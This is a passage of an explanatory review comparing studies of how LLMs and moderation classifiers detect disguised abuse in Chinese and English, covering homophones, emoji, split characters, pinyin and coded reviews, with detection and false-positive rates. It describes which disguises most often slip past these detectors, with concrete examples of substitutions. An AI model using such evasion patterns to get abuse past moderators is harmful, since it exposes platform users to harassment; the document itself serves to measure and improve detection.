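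The researchers say these trials support their choice of prompts, because the original versions usually gave the highest detection rates. But changing the instructions cut Qwen-turbo's detection rate for abuse written in homophones from two thirds to a quarter, so a platform can't assume it will get the higher rate. Detection was still lower for homophones than for emoji under all 12 alternative combinations of model and prompt.

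### Why ToxiCloakCN gives a different ranking

The preprint of ToxiCloakCN found emoji more damaging than homophones. The published version disagrees less with CNTP, since its average scores for the two disguises are almost the same. But in CNTP, scores were lower for homophones than for emoji, by 22 points with Chinese prompts and 25 with English ones. The papers conflict most clearly on GPT-4o with an English prompt, which did worse on emoji in ToxiCloakCN and much worse on homophones in CNTP.

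Fine-tuning is the easiest explanation to set aside. Yang and colleagues only prompted their models in the main comparison, while Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned every LLM except GPT-4o. If fine-tuning caused the disagreement, the fine-tuned models should conflict with CNTP most. Instead, GPT-4o conflicts with it most sharply, and the fine-tuned models agree with it in four of their six published comparisons, where homophones hurt them more.

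*MMBERT* (Xue, Dou and colleagues, 2025) later tested prompted and fine-tuned models on ToxiCloakCN, but it doesn't help rank the disguises because it combines homophones and emoji in one score. Prompted with two examples, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.62, close to its published scores. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.66 when prompted and 0.84 after training on other posts from ToxiCloakCN, so training can change the overall score a great deal.

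Part of the difference probably comes from whether the toxic word itself was changed. CNTP always changes it, but ToxiCloakCN set out to do so only in its published version. Between the preprint and that version, the average macro F1 fell by 0.043 on homophone posts and 0.013 on emoji posts. The score on homophone posts fell relative to the score on emoji posts in seven of the eight comparisons. Targeting the toxic word therefore seems to have moved ToxiCloakCN's ranking closer to CNTP's, although other differences between the versions may have contributed.

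*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the position of a disguise matters in general. The researchers tested 12 newer models on posts from three Chinese collections, including CNTP. They marked the words that decided whether a post was harmful, then altered only those words, only the rest of the post, or both. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points when they altered the deciding words, 2.1 points when they altered the rest and 8.5 points when they altered both. They changed only the shapes of characters, so the experiment doesn't show that targeting the deciding words lowers accuracy more for homophones than for emoji.

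The words around the insult could also explain some of the remaining difference. CNTP leaves them unchanged, but ToxiCloakCN's emoji replaced some of them too, so a model loses much of the context that might help it work out the insult. The homophone rule counted characters instead of words, which can leave more whole words intact.

The choice of score could reverse the ranking of homophones and emoji even if CNTP and ToxiCloakCN had tested identical posts. Suppose a moderator catches 50 of 100 offensive posts written in homophones and wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless ones, for a macro F1 of 0.71. On emoji posts, it catches 74 of 100 offensive ones and wrongly flags 40 of 100 harmless ones, for a macro F1 of 0.67. Homophones are then the harder disguise by detection rate, which CNTP uses, but emoji are harder by macro F1, which ToxiCloakCN uses.

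These numbers are invented, and neither paper reports how often models flagged harmless posts containing emoji. But disguise can raise false positives, an effect CNTP would not show. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, false positives rose by 5.1 points when only the deciding words changed and by 4.8 points when only the surrounding text did.

The emoji also differed. Some of ToxiCloakCN's pairings would puzzle a person. Yang and colleagues describe emoji that suggest the toxic word by meaning, appearance or sound, and their annotators could remove the unreadable ones, so CNTP's emoji may be easier to understand. No one has tested both methods on the same insults, so we can't separate the effect of the emoji from that of the choice of score. A fair test would put both sets of emoji into the same posts, change nothing else, and disguise harmless posts in the same way.

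CNTP is the better guide to abuse in which only the insult is disguised, because it compares disguises on the same post and the same word. It provides strong evidence that the LLMs it tested miss more homophones than emoji, for the emoji it used. ToxiCloakCN suggests that this ranking may not hold for emoji chosen in other ways, and that a higher detection rate on emoji posts does not necessarily mean better moderation.

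### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a retest of newer models on all eight CNTP disguises separately. *Harder to Defend* (2026) gives one combined CNTP figure for each model. GPT-5.4 missed 59% of the toxic posts, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 44%, Qwen3-8B missed 32% and DeepSeek-R1 missed 30%.

The American models look no better than those of 2025, but most of their misses may come from a prompt or a standard of toxicity that made them flag too few posts of any kind. The same models also missed between 44% and 50% of toxic posts from ToxiCN, which nobody had deliberately disguised for the test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed fewer posts in CNTP than in ToxiCN. The two samples were not matched post for post, so the difference between them gives only a rough estimate of how much the disguises raised the miss rate.

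*Harder to Defend* also compares homophones with emoji, using a different set of posts that models often missed even in plain characters. Across four models, the average miss rate was 68% for homophones and 64% for emoji. Homophones were harder for Claude, Gemini and Qwen3, while emoji were slightly harder for GPT-5.4. The averages fall in the same order as in CNTP, but the gap appears much smaller. The two results aren't fully independent, because the software that disguised these posts had learned from CNTP's examples.

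Wang and colleagues' results are more useful for judging whether newer models still have a problem, because each disguised post is paired with its original. Their 12 models included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Altering the shapes of characters raised the share of harmful posts the models missed by an average of 6.1 percentage points, and by 12.5 points when the changes covered both the words that decide whether a post is harmful and the text around them. People shown the altered characters without context identified 99% of them.

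Those increases are smaller than the 17-point loss that split characters caused in CNTP with Chinese prompts. Some of the difference may be real progress, but Wang and colleagues used different posts and labels, and some of their original posts may already have contained disguises. They also did not test emoji or compare homophones with other disguises.

Newer models seem to recognize more slang. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with CNTP, tested insults made from ordinary words that have acquired a new meaning, such as "Android" for a person of low quality. GPT-4o flagged 56% of the toxic posts and Gemini 3 Flash flagged 92%. These words are spelled normally, so a model only has to recognize the new meaning, whereas with a homophone it must also recover the original word.

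## Functional tests of emoji hate and altered spelling

ToxiCloakCN and CNTP both start from real comments, so one post can combine a disguise with slang, irony and a debatable label. When a model misses such a post, the cause is often hard to identify. Functional tests make the cause easier to find because researchers write short, simple sentences that each contain a single difficulty, then check which difficulties a model can't handle.

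### How functional tests work

Functional testing comes from software engineering, where a tester gives a program an input and compares the output with the correct one. For a hate speech detector, the inputs are sentences. Researchers group the sentences into tests by the skill each requires, such as recognizing a threat or reading a misspelled insult, and every sentence in a test has the same correct label. A model that labels only 20% of a test's sentences correctly lacks that skill, at least in the form tested.

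Most of the sentences come from templates. Researchers fill the gap in "I hate [group]" with the names of six groups, which creates six test cases and lets them check whether a model protects some groups less well than others.

Many hateful test cases have near-identical partners that are not hateful. These pairs help testers tell whether a model's classification depends on the meaning of the sentence or on a single word. A model that flagged every mention of women would be right about "I hate women", but it would also flag "I love women".

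These tests cover hate speech, which is narrower than offensive language. Hate speech here means abuse aimed at people because they belong to a protected group, such as a race, religion or gender. Other abuse counts as non-hateful, so some of the non-hateful examples paired with hateful ones are still unpleasant.

The test sentences are meant to be easy, so a low score is good evidence of a weakness, but a model with a high score may still fail on real posts. The scores don't measure how often the failure occurs on a platform, because researchers choose how many cases each test contains. If hardly anyone writes the way a test does, a moderator that fails every case in it will miss few posts because of that weakness.

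### HatemojiCheck

In *HATEMOJI*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built HatemojiCheck, a set of 3,930 short English test cases about hate expressed with emoji. They chose the seven skills it tests after reading earlier research and sorting 3,295 tweets with suspicious combinations of emoji and words.

Four of the tests replace words with emoji. In the first three, the emoji stands for a violent verb (a knife for "kill"), the name of a group, or an insulting description (a rat). In the fourth, a "double swap", one emoji replaces the group's name and another replaces the verb or the description. The fifth test adds a hostile emoji to a neutral sentence, such as "My new manager is a woman", which makes it hateful. The sixth adds a cheerful emoji to a plainly hateful sentence. In the seventh, emoji replace letters or parts of words, often in slurs.

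None of the seven skills HatemojiCheck tests involves an emoji chosen for the sound of its name, so the test suite covers only the easier kind of emoji replacement.

The set has 2,126 hateful cases with emoji and 1,804 altered versions of them, in three kinds. One kind changes the target to something unprotected, such as accountants or spiders. Another reverses the sentiment, for example by replacing a rat emoji with a heart. The third removes the emoji or replaces it with words that mean the same thing, which shows whether a model fails because of the emoji or would have failed on the sentence anyway.

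Three annotators labelled every case and could mark sentences as unrealistic. Kirk and colleagues reviewed the 289 cases that caused disagreement or complaints and replaced 119 of them. Agreement on the final set was high (kappa = 0.85).

### What detectors missed in 2021

Kirk and colleagues tested Perspective, a widely used moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. They used its score for attacks on identity, one of several scores it gives a text, and counted anything above 50% as flagged. The table shows the share of cases that Perspective flagged, calculated from its accuracy. The friendly version reverses the sentiment, so flagging it is a mistake.

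| Use of emoji | Hateful cases | Flagged with emoji | Flagged without emoji | Friendly version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a verb | 300 | 94% | about 99% | 80% |
| Replaces a group's name | 120 | 14% | 98% | 0% |
| Replaces a description | 260 | 92% | 98% | 75% |
| Double swap | 288 | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Hostile emoji added | 288 | 73% | 65% (harmless) | 53% |
| Cheerful emoji added | 440 | 93% | 93% | 56% |
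| Emoji inside a word | 430 | 59% | 62% | 43% |

Perspective's flags seem to have depended mainly on the names of groups and very little on the emoji. It flagged 94% of the threats in which a weapon emoji replaced the verb, but also 80% of the sentences in which a friendly emoji, such as praying hands, was used instead. When the threat was aimed at an unprotected target such as "bigots", it flagged only 6%.

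Perspective's reliance on group names also explains its worst results. When an emoji replaced the group's name, Perspective caught 14% of the hateful cases. It caught none of the 288 double swaps. When the same meanings were written in words, it caught nearly all of them.

Perspective's 73% detection rate on sentences with a hostile emoji added is also misleading, because it flagged 65% of the same sentences without the emoji, when they are neutral. Adding the emoji raised the rate by only 8 percentage points. When emoji appeared inside words, Perspective struggled mostly with the sentences themselves, since it caught only 62% of them in ordinary spelling.

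A research classifier had the same weakness. It was a variant of BERT trained on a very large collection of English posts, few of which contained emoji. It caught 33% of cases where an emoji replaced a group's name and 3% of the double swaps. On group names, its accuracy was 66 points lower with emoji than with words. It did better than Perspective on emoji inside words, catching 85%.

Overall, Perspective was right on 66% of the emoji cases and 82% of their no-emoji partners. This 16-point gap probably understates the effect of emoji, because the partners include the neutral sentences about a new manager, most of which Perspective got wrong. Without that test, the gap is about 22 points. Roughly nine tenths of the loss in accuracy comes from the two tests in which an emoji replaces a group's name.

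Those two tests use only six emoji, one for each group. The emoji for Muslims is a person wearing a turban, which Kirk and colleagues chose because Twitter users commonly used it to mean Muslims, although its official description doesn't mention religion. The result is therefore strong evidence that two detectors in 2021 did not treat a few particular emoji as names for people, but much weaker evidence about emoji in general. It also doesn't measure how much real abuse got past Perspective in this way.

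### ChatGPT on the same cases

In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) gave the whole set to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then used in ChatGPT. They included a definition of hate speech in the prompt and asked for a yes or no. The model is long out of date, so the results are useful mainly for comparing an early LLM with the classifiers before it.

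ChatGPT flagged 89% of the hateful cases and about 23% of the non-hateful ones, while Perspective flagged 71% and 35%. Das and colleagues call their overall figures F1 scores, but the figures match the share of correct answers in each class, which can be calculated from their individual test results.

| Use of emoji | Flagged with emoji | Flagged without emoji | Friendly version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
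| Replaces a verb | 98% | 85% | 30% |
| Replaces a group's name | 98% | 99% | 2% |
| Replaces a description | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Double swap | 74% | 92% | 0% |
| Hostile emoji added | 85% | 3% (harmless) | 0% |
| Cheerful emoji added | 64% | 99% | 4% |
| Emoji inside a word | 100% | 100% | 48% |

ChatGPT made almost no errors on emoji used in place of group names, which Perspective had failed on. It also responded to a hostile emoji as a reader would, flagging 85% of the sentences when they included the emoji and 3% when they didn't. Double swaps were harder, but it caught 74% of them.

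Models that take emoji into account can misclassify text because of them. Adding a cheerful emoji to a hateful sentence cut ChatGPT's detection rate from 99% to 64%, even though every hateful word was still there in ordinary spelling. Das and colleagues suggest that the positive emoji interfered with the model's choice of label. Perspective flagged 93% of these sentences with or without the emoji, probably because it made so little use of emoji. The classifiers that Kirk and colleagues later trained on emoji examples also did slightly worse than Perspective on these sentences.

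Oddly, ChatGPT caught more threats when an emoji replaced the verb than when the verb was written out. This may be because the written versions are not exact translations. Kirk and colleagues used a single word to cover several emoji, and a word such as "harm" is milder than a picture of a gun. The test also included only 60 sentences with the verb written out, so the 85% caught reflects nine misses.

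Some of ChatGPT's false positives are errors only under the test's definition of hate speech. It flagged 60% of the threats against unprotected targets, such as a wish to knife all bigots. These count as mistakes because bigots are not a protected group, but many platforms would want to remove such threats. ChatGPT also flagged 30% of the friendly versions, which is a clearer failure.

When emoji appeared inside words, ChatGPT caught all 430 hateful cases but also flagged almost half of the reversed versions, which include sentences objecting to people who use a slur. The emoji probably contributed little to these false positives, because ChatGPT also had trouble with condemnations of hate that contained no emoji. In a separate set of English tests without emoji, Das and colleagues found that it gave the right answer on only 41% of sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it.

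### Homophones in the Mandarin tests

*MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended an earlier set of English functional tests to ten other languages. The English set tests altered spelling with missing letters, extra spaces and digits in place of letters. Native speakers instead wrote three tests for Mandarin, which cover homophones (F32), split characters (F33) and pinyin (F34).

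In one F32 example, 沙 (shā, "sand") replaces its exact homophone 杀 (shā, "kill") in a threat. In an F34 example, the letters "si" replace 死 (sǐ, "die"). *SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Mandarin cases to Singapore, with local target groups, and kept their numbering.

Three studies report scores on these tests for individual models. The table compares these scores with those on F1, a test of plain expressions of hatred in ordinary spelling. Every case in these four tests is hateful, so all the figures are detection rates.

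| Model | Plain hate | Homophones | Split characters | Pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTC (2022) | 76.4% | 89.3% | 87.7% | 76.5% |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 100% | 97.1% | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B (2024) | 99.3% | 68.3% | 69.9% | 79.5% |
| SeaLLM-7B (2024) | 92.8% | 62.1% | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B (2024) | 89.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% | 58.9% |
| mBERT (2024) | 44.6% | 21.7% | 33.3% | 41.1% |
| SEA-LION-7B (2024) | 5.8% | 18.0% | 15.1% | 4.1% |

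XTC is a multilingual classifier that Röttger and colleagues trained on labelled tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, but none in Mandarin. The ChatGPT scores come from Das and colleagues. Ng and colleagues fine-tuned the five models from 2024 on labelled posts in English, Malay and Mandarin. The Mandarin posts came from COLD, as did those in the ToxiCloakCN study.

Mistral, SeaLLM and LLaMA2 give the clearest evidence of a weakness with homophones. They caught about 90% or more of the plain hate, but each did 31 or 32 points worse on homophones. All three also did worse on homophones than on split characters or pinyin, which agrees with CNTP.

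The other two models from 2024 were poor at detecting hate of any kind, so their scores on altered spelling show little about the effect of disguise. SEA-LION, for example, detected only 17% of all the hateful Mandarin cases and 18% of those written in homophones.

XTC and ChatGPT do not show this weakness on homophones. ChatGPT lost only 3 points on them, and XTC did better on them than on plain hate. Both models also did better on homophones than on split characters or pinyin, while Mistral, SeaLLM and LLaMA2 did worse on homophones than on either. The reason for the disagreement is unclear because the three studies used different models, prompts and training data, and Ng and colleagues revised the sentences.

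ChatGPT's 97% is surprisingly high, given that GPT-4o, a newer model, flagged only 49% of CNTP's homophone posts with a Chinese prompt. The functional tests seem to be much easier. Only one of the eight characters in the threat with 沙 is disguised. The next character is 死 ("die"), and the targeted group is named in ordinary writing. A model could flag the sentence without working out that 沙 stands for "kill". In CNTP, the disguise hides the toxic part of the post, leaving fewer clues.

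The comparison with plain hate is also rougher than those in HatemojiCheck, where the no-emoji versions keep the rest of the sentence the same. The Mandarin baseline consists of different sentences. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. XTC scored 13 points higher on homophones than on plain expressions of hatred, but 9 points lower than on direct threats, 98% of which it caught.

A more serious gap, which CNTP shares, is that the spelling tests contain no harmless sentences with homophones, split characters or pinyin, so they can't show whether a model overcorrects by flagging harmless uses of these spellings. ChatGPT and Mistral often flagged other kinds of harmless sentence. ChatGPT flagged about a third of the non-hateful Mandarin cases, and Mistral flagged almost half, including every sentence that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Mistral still missed nearly a third of the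 homophone cases.

The labels in the original Mandarin set are less certain than labels in a functional test should be. For 11.5% of the cases, most annotators disagreed with the expert's label. Röttger and colleagues kept these cases because their experts blamed most disagreements across all the languages on annotators not following the instructions. Ng and colleagues had annotators check their version again and left out the cases whose labels the annotators did not confirm.

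Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, ran the Mandarin cases from the Singapore version of the tests on 12 newer LLMs. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall F1 at 0.83, followed by Google's small open model Gemma at 0.77 and its larger Gemini at 0.75. DeepSeek scored 0.67. These scores cover all the Mandarin tests, most of which use ordinary spelling, so they don't measure how well a model handles homophones.

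The researchers report that homophones and split characters lowered the accuracy of several models on the separate tests before any fine-tuning. They do not list pinyin among the disguises that did so. The weakness therefore persisted in the models of 2022 to 2024, but this is limited evidence of how large it still is.

The researchers also fine-tuned nine of the 12 models, all of them open, again using posts from COLD for Mandarin. Seven of the nine then scored lower on the Mandarin cases, and Gemma's score fell by 12 points. Ng and colleagues suggest that the training posts contained too few disguised spellings. That could explain part of the fall, but they did not test it by adding such spellings to the training data.

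## Posts that real users disguised

Researchers wrote or altered the disguised posts in most of the tests so far. People trying to get abuse past a filter may choose better replacements than a program does. The most direct evidence about posts that real users disguised is PCR-ToxiCN, a collection that Guo and colleagues built from RedNote comments in 2025. Each of its 500 comments contains a replacement by sound. GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged 6 of the 250 harmless ones.

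### What the commenters wrote

Most of the comments (352) replace characters with other characters. Another 87 use letters, 32 use digits and 29 mix these methods. One commenter compares someone to water because even after boiling they are 沸物 (fèiwù, "boiling stuff"), which sounds the same as 废物 (fèiwù, "worthless trash"). A harmless comment reads "I'm not Sister Li", in which 李姐 (lǐ jiě, "Sister Li") stands for 理解 (lǐjiě, "understand").

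Three native speakers labelled every comment. They agreed more closely on whether a comment was offensive than ToxiCN's annotators did (a kappa of 0.82, compared with 0.62), perhaps partly because Guo and colleagues had removed comments that were unclear without context. The researchers also paraphrased longer comments to protect privacy, so some posts are not in the user's exact words.

Near-homophones are more common than exact homophones in the collection, making up 211 of the offensive comments (84%) and 159 of the harmless ones (64%). The researchers looked for examples of each form by hand, so these shares are only a rough guide to what people write on RedNote.

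### Why near-homophones should be harder

Guo and colleagues argue that users' near-homophones are harder to decode than the replacements a program takes from a dictionary. To decode an exact homophone, a model only has to check other characters with the same sound. There are more candidates if the tone may have changed, and many more if the consonant or vowel may have changed as well.

They describe earlier tests, including ToxiCloakCN, as relying mainly on matching pinyin without tones, so the only near-homophones these tests produce are those that differ in tone. Users also make looser substitutions, such as one commenter's use of the digit 3 (sān) for the first syllable of 傻子 (shǎzi), "fool". The initial, the final and the tone all differ, so a dictionary of homophones would not list the pair. Users can also pick a replacement that gives the whole sentence an innocent meaning, which a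 program choosing characters at random will seldom do.

### What the models missed

The researchers tested seven models, all now old. The instructions to the models defined offensiveness, and the standard version warned that the text might contain homophones. Five of the models also judged the comments with a prompt asking them to reason step by step before answering. The other two, OpenAI's o3-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, are reasoning models, which do this by default. The F1 scores are for the offensive class only.

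| Model | Missed | Wrongly flagged | F1 | Missed, step by step | Wrongly flagged, step by step | F1, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 | 0.597 | 157 | 6 | 0.533 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 132 | 16 | 0.615 | 146 | 16 | 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 145 | 21 | 0.559 | 158 | 19 | 0.510 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 119 | 37 | 0.627 | 149 | 20 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 104 | 38 | 0.662 | 132 | 15 | 0.616 |
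| o3-mini | 114 | 19 | 0.672 | – | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 107 | 34 | 0.670 | – | – | – |

The model o3-mini judged 73% of the comments correctly. It caught 54% of the abuse and wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless comments. F1 scores make the models look worse than they were, because a moderator that flagged every comment would be right only half the time but would score 0.667, barely below the models' best score of 0.672.

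All seven models missed offensive comments far more often than they flagged harmless ones. Every comment contained odd spelling, but the models did not treat it as a sign of abuse. GPT-4o was the most cautious about flagging, catching 44% of offensive comments and wrongly flagging 2% of harmless ones. Its detection rate on CNTP's homophones was similar with a Chinese prompt.

### Characters, letters and digits

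The next table shows the results by type of replacement for QwQ-32B and the three Qwen2.5 models with standard prompts. The last column gives the F1 score for flagging every comment in the group, which depends only on the share that is offensive.

| Replacement | Offensive | Harmless | F1, four models | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 169 | 183 | 0.44–0.59 | 0.65 |
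| Letters | 50 | 37 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.73 |
| Digits | 13 | 19 | 0.53–0.82 | 0.58 |
| Mixed | 18 | 11 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.77 |
| Exact homophones | 39 | 91 | 0.45–0.58 | 0.46 |
| Near-homophones | 211 | 159 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.73 |

Character replacements were much harder than letter replacements for every model. The letter group has a larger share of offensive comments, which raises its F1, but judging by the last column, this probably explains only a small part of the gap. The digit and mixed groups are too small to rank. The digit group has 13 offensive comments, so one more miss lowers its detection rate by almost 8 percentage points.

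Models scored high on the letter replacements in PCR-ToxiCN, although pinyin initials were nearly as hard as homophones in CNTP. CNTP shortened whatever toxic phrase a post contained, which can produce initials that few people use. PCR-ToxiCN's example of a letter replacement is a very common abbreviation of a vulgar word for "idiot", which will have appeared many times in a model's training data. Its letter group also includes full pinyin, which was among the easiest disguises in CNTP. Users' disguises are therefore not always harder to detect than artificial ones, since a popular abbreviation can become as recognizable as the word it replaces.

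All four models had a higher F1 on near-homophones than on exact ones, which seems to contradict the researchers' argument. The gap was wide for Qwen2.5-72B (0.710 compared with 0.485). Guo and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of exact homophones. A small sample makes a score less certain, but the low share of offensive comments in that group is a better explanation for the low F1. Even with the same detection and false positive rates in both groups, Qwen2.5-72B would have an F1 of about 0.69 on near-homophones and 0.60 on exact ones.

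That leaves more than half of the gap unexplained. Letter replacements probably account for some of it. The researchers sorted all 500 comments into the two groups, and a pair of initials can't be an exact homophone, so most of the easy comments with letter replacements are presumably among the near-homophones. A fair comparison, which no one has yet made, would use only character replacements and report detection rates. Near-homophones are plausibly harder for models, but PCR-ToxiCN does not show it.

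### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the F1 score of all five models. Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with 这大厦避风了, "This building is sheltered from the wind". Read aloud with slightly different tones, it means that an idiot has gone crazy. The vulgar word for "idiot" combines the last syllable of "building" with the first syllable of "sheltered from the wind", so a model that divides the sentence into its ordinary words splits the insult.

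GPT-4o described the sentence as ordinary, found no personal attack in it and reported no offensive homophones. Qwen2.5-32B reasoned that a building can keep out the wind. Both models gave orderly reasons, but they judged the sentence as written and didn't try reading it by sound, so the additional steps only supported the wrong interpretation.

The prompt affected the models differently. GPT-4o missed 16 more offensive comments and wrongly flagged the same number of harmless ones, so it became less accurate. Qwen2.5-72B missed 28 more but wrongly flagged 23 fewer, so its accuracy hardly changed (from 71.8% to 70.6%). The prompt mainly made that model less likely to flag any comment, whether offensive or harmless. A platform that cares most about avoiding false positives might prefer the second prompt.

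The two reasoning models had the highest F1 scores, so the results don't show that reasoning is harmful in general. QwQ-32B caught 143 of the offensive comments, while Qwen2.5-32B caught 131 with the standard prompt and 101 with the step-by-step prompt. Training a model to reason may teach it to consider a second interpretation, which a one-line request to think step by step apparently did not do. Adding the pinyin to the prompt, which shows the pronunciation, reduced misses for both models tested that way.

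### A level and not a drop

PCR-ToxiCN has no undisguised versions of its comments, so it can measure how many disguised comments a model misses but not how many of those misses the disguise caused. GPT-4o might have missed some of the 141 comments even if they had been written plainly, since newer models missed many plainly written toxic posts from ToxiCN in *Harder to Defend*.

Writing an undisguised version of each comment would not always work. The insult about water depends on a pun and makes no sense with the ordinary word for "trash". A study of coded restaurant and shop reviews shows that comparing the comments with other undisguised posts would not solve the problem either.

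In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) studied Chinese reviews of American businesses on Google Maps. Some reviewers hide complaints from the business and translation software. The title refers to 报吃 (bào chī, "newspaper eat"), which sounds like 不好吃 (bù hǎo chī, "not tasty") said quickly. The researchers asked models to predict each review's star rating and measured the mean squared error, for which lower is better.

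The coded reviews were apparently harder for DeepSeek-V3.2 to rate for some reason other than the disguise. Its error was 0.47 on ordinary reviews and 0.80 on coded ones, and it was still 0.82 when Wan and colleagues replaced the coded words with their meanings. Decoding reduced GPT-5-mini's error from 0.68 to 0.55, close to its 0.52 on ordinary reviews. The error of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 1.90 to 1.27. The reviews are of restaurants and shops, so these numbers can't be applied to abuse, but they show that a gap between disguised posts and unrelated plain ones may have little to do with the disguise.

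### Newer models and false positives

A later test of offence detection in Chinese written in users' own style found more false positives. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language*, assembled 1,099 texts in Chouxiang ("abstract") style, which playfully mixes homophones, emoji, letters and altered characters. The style began around 2015, partly as a way to evade censorship, and many people now use it for harmless jokes. Some of the texts come from Tieba, the video site Bilibili and the microblogging site Weibo, and recruited users of the style wrote others.

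The prompt described the style and told each model to restore the hidden words before judging whether the text was toxic. Lin and colleagues report accuracy, F1 and a correlation between the models' answers and the correct labels. Together, these scores imply that about 46% of the texts are toxic and that the models had roughly the following detection and false positive rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Detection rate | False positive rate |
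|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 75% | 60% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 79% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 78% | 37% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 82% | 48% |

Three of the four models caught more than three quarters of the toxic texts, far more than any model did in PCR-ToxiCN, but they also flagged between a third and a half of the harmless ones. Their accuracy was no better than o3-mini's on the RedNote comments. Only Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, flagged fairly few harmless texts, but it missed 40% of the toxic ones.

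The pattern looks like overcorrection, which CNTP and the Mandarin functional tests could not detect. A prompt that tells a model to look for hidden insults may well cause it to flag harmless content. But the harmless texts are also likely to be harder to classify than those in PCR-ToxiCN. Some came from a forum about a streamer famous for a tirade against viewers, where crude language can be friendly or self-mocking. Because the texts mix several kinds of disguise and have no base versions, the scores do not show how much of the difficulty comes from homophones or from emoji.

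### Spotting coded language

Two other studies of real posts test whether models can detect coded language, meaning words whose intended meaning differs from the written one. This task differs from judging offence because a model should flag a disguised compliment but not an insult in plain words. A moderator might still use such a detector to decide which posts need a second look.

Wan and colleagues found 900 coded reviews among the 7,744 they checked by hand. Homophones account for 625 of the 961 labels (a review can have more than one), pinyin or other phonetic letters for 200, and emoji for only 48. Much of the coded language is harmless or even affectionate. The most frequent item, which appears 102 times, replaces a common grammatical word with a homophone to sound cute.

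With a definition and a few examples in the prompt, GPT-5-mini detected 80% of the coded reviews, and 69% of its flags were correct. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 79% and 77%. These models were much better at detecting coded reviews than the models in PCR-ToxiCN were at detecting abuse.

DeepSeek-V3.2 then had to name the type of code. It recognized 57% of the homophones that look like nonsense, but only 46% of those that form a real word or phrase. This fits the example about the building, since a replacement that makes sense has fewer signs of a hidden meaning. The comparison measures detection only indirectly, because a model can detect a code and still put it in the wrong category.

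Coded language was also very rare outside the collection. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese restaurant reviews and found it in 19, or 0.35%. If they tested the models on the full collection, only about 1 in 12 of DeepSeek-V3.2's flags would be correct where coded language is that rare. It is presumably more common in reviews posted by people trying to evade a filter, but nobody has measured how common it is in abusive posts.

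Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues tested newer models on 1,400 English TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts in *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026). Because they searched for likely codewords as well as sampling at random, 45% of the posts are coded, a much higher share than on the platforms. Replacements by sound, such as "not see" for "Nazi", appear in 331 of the roughly 900 coded posts. Emoji and other picture symbols appear in 72, and a few of these emoji stand for a word that sounds like their name.

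The researchers compared a basic prompt with one that described 11 ways of hiding a meaning.

| Posts and model | Coded posts spotted, basic prompt | Coded posts spotted, with the 11 descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| English, GPT-5.4 | 60% | 77% |
| – with a replacement by sound | 65% | 76% |
| – with emoji or symbols | 83% | 93% |
| English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 80% |
| English, DeepSeek V4 | 67% | 73% |

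GPT-5.4 missed about a third of the posts that contained a sound-based replacement and a sixth of those that contained emoji. Sound-based replacements were also missed more often than emoji in CNTP, but these posts are in English and the model is newer. However, some posts contain several codes, and a post counts as spotted if the model noticed any of them. Emoji also stand out in text, which makes them easier to spot but not necessarily easier to understand.

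Firoozfar and colleagues repeated the test on 800 of the Google Maps reviews, about half of them coded. The overall scores they report imply that GPT-5.4 spotted about 17% of the coded reviews with the basic prompt and 42% with the descriptions. DeepSeek V4 rose from 11% to 26%, and Sonnet 4.6 from 54% to about 80%.

GPT-5.4's much lower score doesn't show that it reads Chinese homophones far worse than GPT-5-mini, which spotted 80% of them in the original study. The two studies measured different things. Firoozfar and colleagues looked for hidden sensitive meanings, and their examples came from well-known English codes. Wan and colleagues also counted cute spellings, and drew their examples from the types of code in the reviews. A model may have decoded a playful homophone and reasonably not flagged it because it concealed nothing sensitive. Any of these scores could mislead if quoted without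 the question that the model had to answer.

### Emoji in offensive tweets

The largest study of emoji in real posts, *The Hidden Language of Harm* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), examined how people used them in 9,285 offensive English tweets from 2019. It did not test a moderator or cover homophones. GPT-4 sorted the emoji by their role in each tweet. Few were offensive in themselves, and most strengthened the offence, softened it or had nothing to do with it.

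These roles differ from the emoji replacement in CNTP and HatemojiCheck because the tweets often still contained the offensive words. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o swap harmful emoji for milder ones and asked people to rate 200 of the tweets before and after. The average rating fell from 3.00 to 2.58 on a scale from 1 to 5. The drop came mainly from mildly offensive tweets, because strong insults in the text remained offensive whatever emoji followed them.

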